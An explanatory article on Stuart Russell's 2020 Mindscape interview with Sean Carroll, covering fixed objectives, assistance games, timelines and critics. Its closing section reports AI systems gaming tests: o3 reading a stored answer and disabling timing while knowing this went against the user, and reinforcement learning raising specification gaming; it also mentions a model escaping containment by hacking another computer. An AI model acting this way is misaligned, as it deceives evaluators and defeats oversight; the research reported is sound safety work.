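# Stuart Russell's Answers to Sean Carroll's Questions on AI Risk and Value Alignment (Mindscape, 2020)

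## The 2020 conversation and the case Russell brought to it

*Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* is episode 94 of the Mindscape podcast, released on 27 April 2020 during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. The host, physicist Sean Carroll, talks for about 85 minutes with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They discuss Russell's book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, published the previous October. In the book, Russell argues that researchers have built artificial intelligence (AI) on a foundation that becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, and he proposes a different one.

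Many researchers learned the old foundation from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the classic textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. Even Carroll, who does not work on AI, owned a copy. The first edition, in 1994, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, which Russell has since called "a little equivocal". He changed his mind around 2013. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute on the day his book *Human Compatible* (2019) was published, he said it had struck him back then that researchers had set up the whole field the wrong way, and that he wrote the book to "reorient the field of AI".

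Carroll told listeners that he wanted to find out how realistic the proposal was and how much anyone should worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than people at making decisions in the real world. He already accepted a good part of Russell's case. He said in his introduction that anyone who has programmed a computer knows how hard it is to state exactly what you want, and he later told Russell he was "completely on your side" in seeing no natural tendency for AI to benefit humans. He pressed Russell for details about what the danger would look like and whether anyone could build the remedy.

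### From thermostats to people

Russell defined AI for Carroll as building systems that find ways to achieve objectives people set for them. The objective might be a goal that the system has to plan how to reach, or a reward to collect, such as money made on the stock market. Carroll wondered whether a pocket calculator would then qualify. Russell agreed that there is no sharp line. He sees a continuum from a thermostat, which turns the heat on when the room gets cold, to humans and beyond. A system's place on it depends mostly on its objective and how complicated its surroundings are. Very simple rules can achieve some objectives even in a complicated world. They aren't enough for running a country or teaching someone French, partly because both involve other people, the most complicated environment anyone knows of.

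Comparing the board game Go with driving a car shows how much the objective matters. In Go, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a stone stays where the player puts it. A driver can't be sure what other drivers will do, and nobody has managed to write down what good driving is. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" doesn't mean that the driver should get there no matter what. If an earthquake brings down the Bay Bridge, a human driver understands that the passenger has no use for a 200-mile detour that ends an hour after the flight has left, but a machine given only the destination has no reason to abandon the trip.

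### Utility, and a person who pays three times for one pizza

Carroll asked whether all intelligence comes down to maximising something. Russell answered with the economists' account of rational choice, which begins with a person's preferences, meaning how they rank all the ways the future could go. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

Not every set of preferences allows such numbers. Someone might prefer sausage pizza to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple. If they have a plain pizza, they will pay a little to swap it for sausage, a little more to swap the sausage for pineapple, and more again to swap the pineapple for plain. They have then paid three times and have the pizza they started with. No numbers fit these preferences, because each pizza would need a higher number than itself. Economists therefore require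 preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

Transitivity is one of a handful of axioms from which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, every outcome can be assigned a utility such that the agent always chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. These utilities can be worked out from choices between gambles. For example, if someone ranks sausage pizza first, plain second and pineapple last, sausage can be given a utility of 1 and pineapple 0. The person is then offered either a plain pizza for certain or a lottery that gives sausage with probability *p* and pineapple otherwise. If they have no preference between the two when *p* = 0.7, plain has a utility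 of 0.7.

The "as if" matters because an agent can act this way without calculating anything. Russell pointed out that when a finger comes at your eye, you blink without weighing costs and benefits, yet blinking is the choice a calculation would have led to. He also told Carroll that the axioms are hard to argue with. That is fair for transitivity, where the pizza buyer loses money. It is less clear for the axiom of independence, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. People violate independence fairly regularly in experiments, and some don't think they have made a mistake even when shown the violation.

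Russell added the caveat that in many situations, finding the best action is computationally intractable. An exact algorithm would have to run until the end of the universe, and for a problem twice as big it might need a billion times longer. So people are not perfectly rational, and machines will not be either. People cope by planning in layers (a chapter, then a sentence, then a keystroke), and Russell counted the ability to invent such layers among the half-dozen breakthroughs AI still lacked. He was interested in how much closer to perfect rationality machines could get than humans.

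### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People give the machine a fixed objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route-finder receives a destination and a cost for each road. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a reward function that scores what it does. The approach extends well beyond AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists, for example, control theorists, who minimise costs, and economists, who maximise welfare.

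Russell called this an "engineering mistake" in his conversation with Carroll. The design is safe only if people specify objectives perfectly, which they don't. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. In January, Quanta Magazine (2020) reported the more general argument that nobody can put every goal, exception and caveat into a reward function with the right weights, or even know what the right weights are. A misspecified objective is one that leaves out or misstates something the people who set it care about. Russell's main example for Carroll was a machine whose only goal is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level.

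It took so long for this to look like a mistake partly because it did little harm in the laboratory. A machine with few abilities can do little damage with a wrong objective, and its designers can reset it and try again. Russell was still making the point in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview with him, he gave the example of a robot that can only move around a lab, go to the lift and greet visitors. People can foresee most of what such a robot might do.

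Russell traces the error to a definition of intelligence. A person is intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives, which is reasonable because people are entitled to their own objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, even though the objectives that matter there are those of people.

Russell's diagnosis fits some current systems better than others. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not optimise a fixed objective as he had described. Developers train them to imitate what people write. He argued that because people have goals, a good imitator will probably acquire goals too, and may then pursue them on its own account, as when a chatbot tries to talk a user into marriage. He thinks this makes matters worse. His argument is about what imitation is likely to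 produce and does not rest on measurements of what is inside any model. It also leaves out that developers usually follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning, which brings back a specified reward. Still, his 2020 complaint needs some restating for these systems, because nobody specified a wrong goal for the chatbot that proposes marriage. The complaint still applies in that nobody built the chatbot to serve the user's preferences.

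### Three principles

*Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles. Russell means them as guidance for developers, not as rules to type into a machine.

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

"Preferences" here means how a person would like the whole future to unfold, and their taste in pizza is a very small part of that. On this view, an instruction such as "fetch the coffee" is evidence about a much larger set of wishes, most of them unspoken, including the wish not to have their bank account emptied to pay for it.

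The second principle is Russell's largest departure from earlier practice, and he adds a necessary qualification to it in the 2022 essay. If a machine is unsure which of two objectives a person has and can never get more evidence, it can pursue the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is again a fixed objective. Uncertainty changes the machine's behavior only if it can still learn something, from a question it asks or a correction it receives. The proposal therefore depends on people continuing to give machines information while the machines are running. A standard-model machine is the special case in which the objective is already certain.

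This also explains his discomfort with the word "alignment", the usual name for the problem of getting a machine's objectives to match people's. According to InternetUA, Russell told his 2026 interviewer that he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it, because people take the solution to be a machine that knows exactly what humans want. He called that unattainable, and the 2019 principles do not require it.

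Russell uses "behaviour" in the third principle as broadly as "preferences" in the first, including commands, requests, inaction and even social structures. People make mistakes, which makes their preferences harder to infer from their behaviour. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess wanted to lose. To interpret behaviour correctly, the machine needs some account of how people think and where they go wrong, and Russell lists this as an open research problem.

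### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model in which a person knows their own preferences and a machine tries to satisfy them without knowing what they are. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* gives the simplest version, in which the person prefers some futures to others, and their behavior more or less reflects this. The machine's only aim is to satisfy those preferences, and it starts out uncertain what they are. Economists call any situation with more than one decision-maker a game, so the word does not imply a contest. In this game, both players want the person's preferences to be satisfied.

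*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, gave the first full formal statement of the approach. It improved on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone behave and works out what reward they must be pursuing. With the older method, a robot that watches a person in the morning could come to want coffee itself, when it should only learn that the person wants coffee. In the paper's game, the robot's fixed aim is the person's reward. The older method also assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching, but someone with a helper has reason to teach it.

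In their example, a number θ between 0 and 1 describes a person's taste: each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person knows θ and the robot does not. The robot watches the person make two items in any mix, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that started with no idea of θ would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they hardly care and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Nobody has to program the person to teach the robot this way, because both receive the same reward and so both benefit.

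A single number is a poor description of what someone wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) takes the same kind of game to a setting with roughly 10^400 possible goals. Exact optimisation is again a problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another paper Russell co-authored, studies a version that repeats over many rounds while the person's preferences change. Its algorithms are the first for such repeated games that provably run in reasonable time, and in the long run they obtain at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have obtained. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Algorithms may do much better in particular games, but this worst-case limit means that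 a machine will usually have to solve the game approximately.

Russell's claim for the framework is that good conduct follows from it without special rules. A machine in this position has reason to ask permission, to accept correction and even, in a small version called the off-switch game, to let a person switch it off. From about the thirty-fifth minute Carroll tested both the danger and the remedy, in this order:

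- Why worry about superintelligence when a program can pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam without understanding the questions?
- Where would a superintelligent system exist: in a single program, a robot, the cloud, or somehow across the internet?
- How would it get a grip on the physical world?
- Does superintelligence not imply self-awareness, which the fossil fuel industry, Russell's example of a runaway optimiser, lacks?
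- How exactly would it hurt people: by misdirecting the food supply, or through a million subtle interventions on social media?
- Has Russell written algorithms with this built-in uncertainty and watched what they do?
- Would such a machine grow surer of itself over time, and harder to correct?
- What is a human preference, if people do not know their own, change them and contradict themselves?
- Could a superintelligent machine edit the motives its designers gave it?

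## Timelines: whether to worry about machines that still lacked common sense

Carroll asked whether anyone should worry about superintelligence just after he and Russell had spent several minutes discussing how little the AI of 2020 understood. Carroll had brought up a question about whether some fourth graders should hold a roller-skating contest on gravel, sand or blacktop. People find this easy because they know what skates are and what a contest is for. Russell said researchers had known since the 1960s that machines would need such background knowledge to understand language. For a long time they tried to write it down in mathematical logic, but they got stuck on things like omelettes, because "not runny" and "not overcooked" are hard to define. Deep learning, which trains large adjustable networks on data, had since taken over, and nobody was putting common sense into those networks.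 A network trained on millions of animal photographs could name the animals but couldn't work out which of them could pick up a suitcase.

Russell's most striking example was a system built by the Japanese researcher Noriko Arai. He told Carroll that it had passed the University of Tokyo entrance exam without understanding any of the questions, but it never passed. Arai's project, Todai Robot, aimed to pass that exam, but by 2016 the system had only reached roughly the top fifth of candidates on a practice version of the national test that comes before it. That was good enough for many Japanese universities but not for Tokyo, and the team gave up on the goal. Arai did conclude, as Russell reported, that the system could not really read. The example is weaker than he made it sound, but it still supports his point that a machine can score well on an exam without understanding it.

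Carroll's challenge followed naturally. If AI couldn't understand an exam question, why worry about it becoming much smarter than people?

### Half a dozen breakthroughs

Russell told Carroll that the AI systems of 2020 were about half a dozen major breakthroughs short of human level, and that he expected researchers to make those breakthroughs. Even then, something nobody had thought of might be missing, but he thought "we'd be pretty close".

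Russell spent longest on the ability to invent layers of plans. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go, could look about 50 moves ahead. If each move were a command to a muscle, 50 of them would cover about a tenth of a second. Someone who decides to do a PhD commits to roughly a trillion such commands, and can only think about it because they plan in much bigger units. Software could already make very long plans when people supplied the units. Russell mentioned a month's factory schedule with some 600 million operations. But no system could come up with the units itself. He added that even people mostly inherit theirs, since nobody could plan to email someone until other people had invented email.

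Another missing piece was reasoning. Russell said that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, expected deep learning to reach its limits, after which researchers would have to bring back the logic and explicit reasoning of older AI. Whoever worked out how to combine the two would make the next set of breakthroughs.

AI reasoning has improved greatly since then. In Mindscape's *August 2026 Ask Me Anything*, where Carroll answers listeners, a theoretical computer scientist wrote in alarm about progress in his field. An OpenAI model had recently solved the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. This goes well beyond matching exam questions to similar ones in a training set, because nobody had already solved the problem. Models could also easily solve the kind of problem he would give to an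 undergraduate or a new graduate student.

There are also signs of progress on planning. In the same episode, Carroll described a recent OpenAI test in which a model escaped its containment and found the answers by hacking into another computer. This is much less complex than doing a PhD, and it's unclear from the incident whether the model invents reusable units of the kind Russell had in mind. But it means a system can now string together steps that no person laid out for it.

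### The asteroid

Russell said most AI researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. He called himself "a little more conservative" and expected seriously risky systems towards the end of the century. He saw no risk to humanity's existence from the AI of 2020, though he thought social media algorithms were already doing serious harm.

He then asked Carroll to imagine that astronomers had found an asteroid quite likely to hit the Earth in 60 or 70 years. It would be reasonable to worry now. NASA already has an office for planetary defence, even though nobody has found a large asteroid on a collision course. Yet people were investing billions in AI "with no plan for what to do when we succeed".

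Russell's answer contains one claim about when dangerous AI will arrive and another about when to start preparing, and the second can be right even if the first is badly wrong. If it takes 30 years to learn how to build safe machines, a deadline 70 years away leaves room to wait, and a deadline 20 years away means that people are already late. Russell gave Carroll no estimate of how long the work would take, so his date alone doesn't show that it had to begin in 2020. The better reason for starting is that nobody knows how long the work will take or when dangerous AI will arrive, and starting too early does far less harm than starting too late. That reason gets stronger if AI arrives sooner than he said, and even if it arrives later, the work is still worth doing, though less urgent. The argument fails only if dangerous AI is so unlikely that it isn't worth preparing for. Russell's asteroid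 analogy can't rule that out, because he stipulated that the asteroid would probably hit.

Russell recalled in January 2026 that in the 1990s he had thought risky systems were very far away and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became visible. He changed his mind around 2013, during a sabbatical in Paris, when he saw that a roadmap to human-level AI might be taking shape, although nobody had a real one yet. He began working on control then, without waiting to know when human-level AI would arrive.

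A reasonable objection to starting that early is that safety researchers may prepare for the wrong machine, whereas astronomers know what an asteroid is and how it moves. To some extent this happened, since Russell had to restate his complaint about fixed objectives when language models appeared. The mathematics of assistance games has held up better because it doesn't depend on how the machine is built, though someone still has to turn it into a working system.

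Russell himself pointed out another difference, which is that everyone knows what an asteroid impact would do, but it is harder to say how AI would go wrong. He thought this mattered less than it seems. A few thousand years ago, chimpanzees could not have predicted how humans would come to threaten them, and that did not protect them. Humans also became a threat without being better at everything, since chimpanzees, he said, have considerably better short-term memory. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants a detailed scenario before taking the risk seriously. But it assumes that the more capable party won't care about the weaker one, and Russell has to argue that separately for machines, from the objectives people give them.

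### Russell after language models

Language models had changed the field by early 2026, but Russell still thought major breakthroughs were missing. "I've never really bought into this scaling argument," he said in February, as reported in *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. The scaling argument holds that more data and computing power will be enough for language models to reach human-level intelligence. Russell objected that the industry was stuck on training circuits when it could be developing programs, which can express more and would need much less data and energy. A circuit passes its input through a fixed set of connections, whereas a program can repeat a step as often as a problem requires, so a few lines of code may replace an enormous circuit.

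The contrast is less sharp for the newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and then work from them. In January Russell described these models as a combination of language models with classical algorithms that search through many possible lines of thought, which is close to the merger he had discussed with Carroll in 2020. He thought they were nearer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in every respect, but probably still not enough to reach it. He declined to say what new ideas were needed.

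Russell's gut feeling was that there was about a 25 per cent chance of the breakthroughs coming in time to keep the investment bubble from bursting. Without them, he thought, the technology could not earn back what investors had spent. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher who worries about the risks, was more confident about progress and called a stall "a minority scenario" in *We could hit a wall* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was closer to Russell on what progress would require. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he regarded 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a new age of research to follow.

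Russell gave one chance in four that AGI would arrive before the boom ends. Since a boom on this scale is unlikely to last for decades, those odds imply a much earlier date than the "towards the end of the century" he gave Carroll. He attached no year to the odds, and he did not say that AGI would never come if the bubble burst. Researchers could still make the breakthroughs afterwards, with less money. The Erdős result came several months after these interviews, and it counts against the idea that the current approach could achieve little more, at least in mathematics.

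Meanwhile his case for preparing had become more urgent. He said in January that the 25 per cent scenario was in a way the worse one, because people would then have machines more powerful than themselves and no way to control them. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he told AFP in February that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He also thought the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but could not do it alone, since their investors would replace them. He did not have to believe that AGI was close to argue for preparing, because a one-in-four chance is reason enough if nobody has a plan for it.

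### Carroll and the doughnut chessboard

Carroll became more sceptical of superintelligence than he had sounded in 2020. In a solo episode, Carroll (2023) called claims that AGI was near "completely wrong". His main argument was that large language models do not model the world. Nothing in their training on text tells them to represent a table, a chessboard or anything else. A model might develop such a representation by itself because it helped with the text, but Carroll thought this would be remarkable and saw no evidence for it. Sensible answers didn't count, in his view, because sensible-sounding answers are what the training is for. (He objected to the word "values" for these systems on similar grounds.)

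So he looked for questions where familiar words would lead to a wrong answer. He asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up, with his bare hands, a cast-iron skillet he had used the day before to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. It warned him about severe burns. He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, whether the product of two integers is more likely to be prime when the numbers are larger. GPT-4 correctly stated that the product of two integers greater than one can never be prime, but then concluded that such a product is "almost always" not prime and that this becomes more likely for larger numbers.

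His favourite test was to ask whether white or black would generally win on a chessboard with its opposite edges joined, like the surface of a doughnut. A piece can leave this board on one side and come back on the other. In the usual starting position, the two kings are at opposite ends of the same column. Joining those ends puts the kings next to each other, so white, who moves first, can take black's king immediately. A strict player might say that the position is illegal before anyone moves, but either way there is no game to analyse. GPT-4 discussed at length how the new geometry would affect the middle game and the endgame, and suggested that white might keep some advantage from moving first.

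This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not using a representation of the board when it gave that answer, but much weaker evidence about language models in general. Carroll counted failures as evidence against a world model but did not count successes as evidence for one, so no set of answers could have changed his conclusion. Looking inside a network avoids this problem, and researchers had already done so in a small case. They trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Carroll knew that experts disagreed, called none of his examples definitive and asked listeners to correct him.

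He had also said in 2023 that if you asked a language model about an unsolved problem in physics, it would only repeat what people had already said. By August 2026 his position on mathematics was quite different. He told the worried computer scientist that computers were going to be much better than people at disproving some conjectures and doing some calculations, and that the other sciences would eventually follow. He still thought the models were bad at finding profound new questions, and no good at the conceptual part of his own research, which is mostly working out which equations to solve. He used them all the time for smaller jobs, such as plotting solutions to equations he already had.

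His view of the danger changed less. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Carroll described it in Mindscape's *November 2025 Ask Me Anything* as "good intentions aimed in the completely wrong direction". He doesn't think intelligence can be measured on a single scale, so he sees no threshold at which machines become "super". He also asked whether people would want to delay something that might cure cancer. Russell said in January that he had not meant the statement as a ban, but that AGI should wait until there was a way of making it safe that convinced scientists and that the public broadly accepted.

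Carroll's objection applies to the idea of a machine that outranks people on a single scale of intelligence, but it has little force against Russell's argument. Russell had told him in 2020 that a machine could be dangerous without beating people at everything, if it were much better than they are at making decisions in the real world.

Carroll worries about people giving AI responsibility for crucial things it can't be trusted with. He read the OpenAI containment incident this way because, by his account, the company had turned off the safeguards that would have prevented it. In August he said AI was dangerous only because of "good old natural human stupidity". Russell also blames a human mistake, the standard model, but he thinks the mistake gets more dangerous as machines get more capable. The incident fits both accounts, because people turned off the safeguards and a less capable model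 could not have made use of that.

### The world in 50 years

Carroll ended the 2020 conversation by asking what AI might have done for the world in 50 years. Assuming people had solved the problem of control, Russell said, AI and robots could give everyone on Earth the standard of living of well-off people in the West, without any science-fiction advances. He said this would raise world GDP about tenfold, and he valued that increase at 13,500 trillion dollars in today's money. US GDP was then about 20 trillion dollars a year.

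He didn't explain the calculation, but simple assumptions give the same result. If the world economy produces 75 trillion dollars a year, a tenfold rise adds nine times that, or 675 trillion a year. If the extra income lasts forever and each year's wait reduces its value by 5 per cent, it is worth 675 ÷ 0.05 = 13,500 trillion dollars today.

That calculation assumes the increase starts immediately. On the same assumptions, an increase starting in 50 years would be worth about 1,200 trillion dollars today, and one starting in 80 years, near the end of the century, about 270 trillion. The later date is Russell's own, and using it makes his headline figure 50 times smaller. His comparison still holds, because the investments he had in mind were tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

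Russell was less sure what people would do with themselves. If machines did everything, people might stop learning and trying, and he thought few would want such a future. Machines that understood human preferences would therefore have to refuse, at some point, to keep doing things like tying people's shoelaces. He expected that to be an interesting discussion "in a few decades' time".

By February 2026 Russell was already worried about an "atrophy of mental capabilities" in people who leave their writing and reasoning to AI. Carroll had a similar worry about students, and no longer sets take-home exams. In August he told Mindscape listeners about a professor at Brown University whose take-home exams used to average about 70 per cent, until suddenly everyone was getting 95. The professor moved the next exam into the classroom. Several students dropped the course, and of the 50 or so in the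 class only two or three did as well as they had at home. The pressure of a classroom exam may explain some of that gap, but it can't explain why the take-home marks had jumped.

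## Specification: the machine told to restore carbon dioxide levels

Carroll asked whether he should picture superintelligence, however far off, as a program that someone writes in C++, a robot, something spread across the cloud, or something that arises by itself out of the internet. Russell thought the single robot of science fiction was extremely unlikely. He expected a composite system that draws on a good part of the world's cloud computing.

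Harm could also come from many systems interacting. Russell's example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms took about a trillion dollars off the value of US shares in about 20 minutes. He said people had to shut the market down and undo all the trades, which overstates the response. An automatic safeguard paused one futures market for five seconds, most prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades.

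Russell was mainly concerned with a capable system that has the wrong objective. He said it would not need a body to change the world, because Hitler did so with words, and anything connected to the internet can use words.

For years, Russell had used the story of King Midas to explain this failure. In Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), he says that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too, and then offered him a magic word for turning chosen objects to gold. Midas's request was incomplete evidence of what he wanted. Russell told Carroll that Midas dies in misery, but in Ovid's version the god who granted the wish lets him wash it off in a river. Russell's ending suits his argument better, because he thinks a machine much more capable than people might leave them no way to take a wish back.

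### The fossil fuel industry

Carroll wondered whether this was really a danger from "artificial stupidity", meaning algorithms that do their job badly. Russell replied that the algorithm does its job extremely well, but people have described the job wrongly. He suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm with replaceable human parts. Its objective is something like a stream of future profits, and people have failed to stop it from damaging the world.

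Carroll replied that nobody would call the fossil fuel industry superintelligent, because it has no self-awareness. He thought people who use the word imagine something that knows what it is doing and wants to do it. Russell didn't claim that the industry was self-aware. His argument depends only on a system being good at reaching an objective, so Carroll's objection doesn't affect it.

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, gave a better objection in a June 2020 debate with Russell hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Russell used the same example there and credited it to the inventor Danny Hillis. Pinker had a simpler explanation: people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. This explains better than Russell's version why the industry is so hard to stop, since its customers want what it sells. But it is compatible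 with Russell's point, because the industry's objective leaves out damage that nobody has to pay for.

The industry also differs from Midas's wish in that many people who work in it understand climate change well, and some care about it a great deal. The industry keeps producing oil anyway, which shows that a system may not change what it does even when people inside it understand the problem.

### One more rule

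Carroll asked how vividly Russell could describe the harm, and whether the machine would misdirect the food supply or make a million subtle interventions on social media. Russell's difficulty was that whenever he describes a scenario, someone proposes a rule against it, so he described what happens when people add those rules.

Someone tells a machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. This is a reasonable thing to ask of a person, who already shares most of our other wishes about the future. The machine works out that the carbon dioxide comes from human economic activity and gets rid of the humans. If people instead tell it to restore the level without killing anyone, it runs a social media campaign for decades to persuade people that having children is immoral, and humanity dies out. If people added another restriction, the machine would find a way around that too.

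The rules keep failing because each one protects only what it names. Suppose a region has 100 units of land, with 55 for food, 30 for homes, 5 for schools and 10 for forest that absorbs carbon. A machine whose only objective is to absorb carbon turns all 100 into forest. If people add a rule that 55 units must grow food, the machine keeps exactly 55 and plants trees where the homes and schools were. If they protect the homes as well, it still replaces the schools with forest. Russell made the general point to Pinker that an optimiser will typically push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme, because doing so gains a little more of what the objective includes.

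Pinker objected that all the frightening stories involve a machine with a single goal, whereas even a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called this a red herring. A machine with a thousand goals still needs a way to trade them off, and that gives it a single ranking of possible futures. The ranking will be wrong wherever the list of goals is incomplete. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things they care about, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell accepted that adding more to the objective reduces the risk, but claimed that people can't know when they have added enough.

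The carbon dioxide story also assumes that the machine could kill everyone, or influence billions of people for decades without anybody stopping it, and that it would pursue only its target and treat each rule as an obstacle to get around. The climate science is slightly wrong, too. Removing people would end their emissions, but a good part of the carbon dioxide they have already added would stay in the air for more than a thousand years. The machine would still have to take that carbon dioxide out of the air, and if it could do so on a large enough scale, it might not need to remove any people.

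Pinker thought nobody would give such a machine control of the planet without testing it first. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still missed an arithmetic error (in division, not multiplication as he said). He also recalled Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, saying that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell asked him about maximising clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, said it was the wrong objective.

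That is a good answer to the claim that nobody would make such a mistake. It also shows a company noticing the mistake and changing course. Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because there would probably be early warnings, and people would either solve the problem or restrict the technology. He offered the carbon dioxide machine as an illustration of how a design fails, not as a forecast.

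### Would an intelligent machine know better?

Russell told Carroll that Pinker and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had also been a guest on Mindscape, believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would naturally benefit humans. He saw no reason to expect this, and asked why it would not decide to benefit Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous, or bacteria, or aliens on the other side of the galaxy. Carroll already agreed with him, so nobody in the conversation defended the opposing view. Pinker's and Mitchell's own arguments differ from the one Russell attributed to them.

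Pinker and Russell start from the same premise. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," and argued that a clever machine would therefore have no built-in urge to dominate anyone. Russell, who traces this distinction to the philosopher David Hume, uses it to argue that the machine would have no built-in urge to help anyone either.

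In discussing Midas, Pinker comes closer to the view Russell described. He thinks intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so in his view a machine that flooded a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level would be stupid. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar complaint in his 2019 review of *Human Compatible* for *Nature*. He struggled to see any intelligence in the book's example of a machine that asphyxiates humanity while deacidifying the oceans.

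The dispute is partly about the word "intelligent". Russell suggested to Pinker that they drop it and talk about a "superoptimizer" instead. Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but thought it would be too unintelligent for anyone to put in charge.

Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. She expects that if anyone ever builds a generally intelligent machine, its objectives will develop along with its other qualities as it lives in human society. The common sense, values and social judgment "without which general intelligence cannot exist" will then temper how it pursues those objectives. She says she can't prove this.

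The krill reply doesn't work against Mitchell, because her machine would grow up among people, as we do, and so would care about people and not krill. A better reply is that growing up among people doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Hitler, Russell's example of someone who did enormous harm with words, had whatever common sense and social judgment general intelligence requires. Even if Mitchell is right about how minds develop, a machine with values could still have bad ones.

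The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), agreed that it might well understand this, but said the problems would be "none of its concern". Becoming more capable need not change a machine's goals, just as becoming a better driver doesn't make someone refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. A machine could predict exactly how people would feel about its plan and use the prediction only to stop them from interfering.

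### Models that know they are cheating

In 2019 this was an argument about imaginary machines. Language models have since made part of it testable, because they are quite good at working out what people mean, as Pinker expected. The question is whether understanding what someone wants is enough to make a model do it.

Some of the best evidence is about reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. One task was to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The scoring software had already computed the right answer so it could check the result. o3 wrote a program that found this stored answer, returned it, and disabled the timing, so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether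 this followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

METR also varied the instructions on another task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still cheated in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

These tasks made cheating unusually tempting. Across METR's general set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring program there. o3 gave its ten answers after it had cheated, so they show that it could recognise cheating but don't show that it had the user's wishes in mind while cheating. METR suggests models may treat such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are allowed. The 14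 runs count against that explanation, though o3 may have realised that the scientists were not real.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied where the behaviour comes from, using eight settings they built in which a model could cheat. In one, the model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The model was told that the scoring program would check only for an answer in the right format, so it could score well by making one up. The researchers compared four open models with versions given further reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The further training increased cheating in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent.

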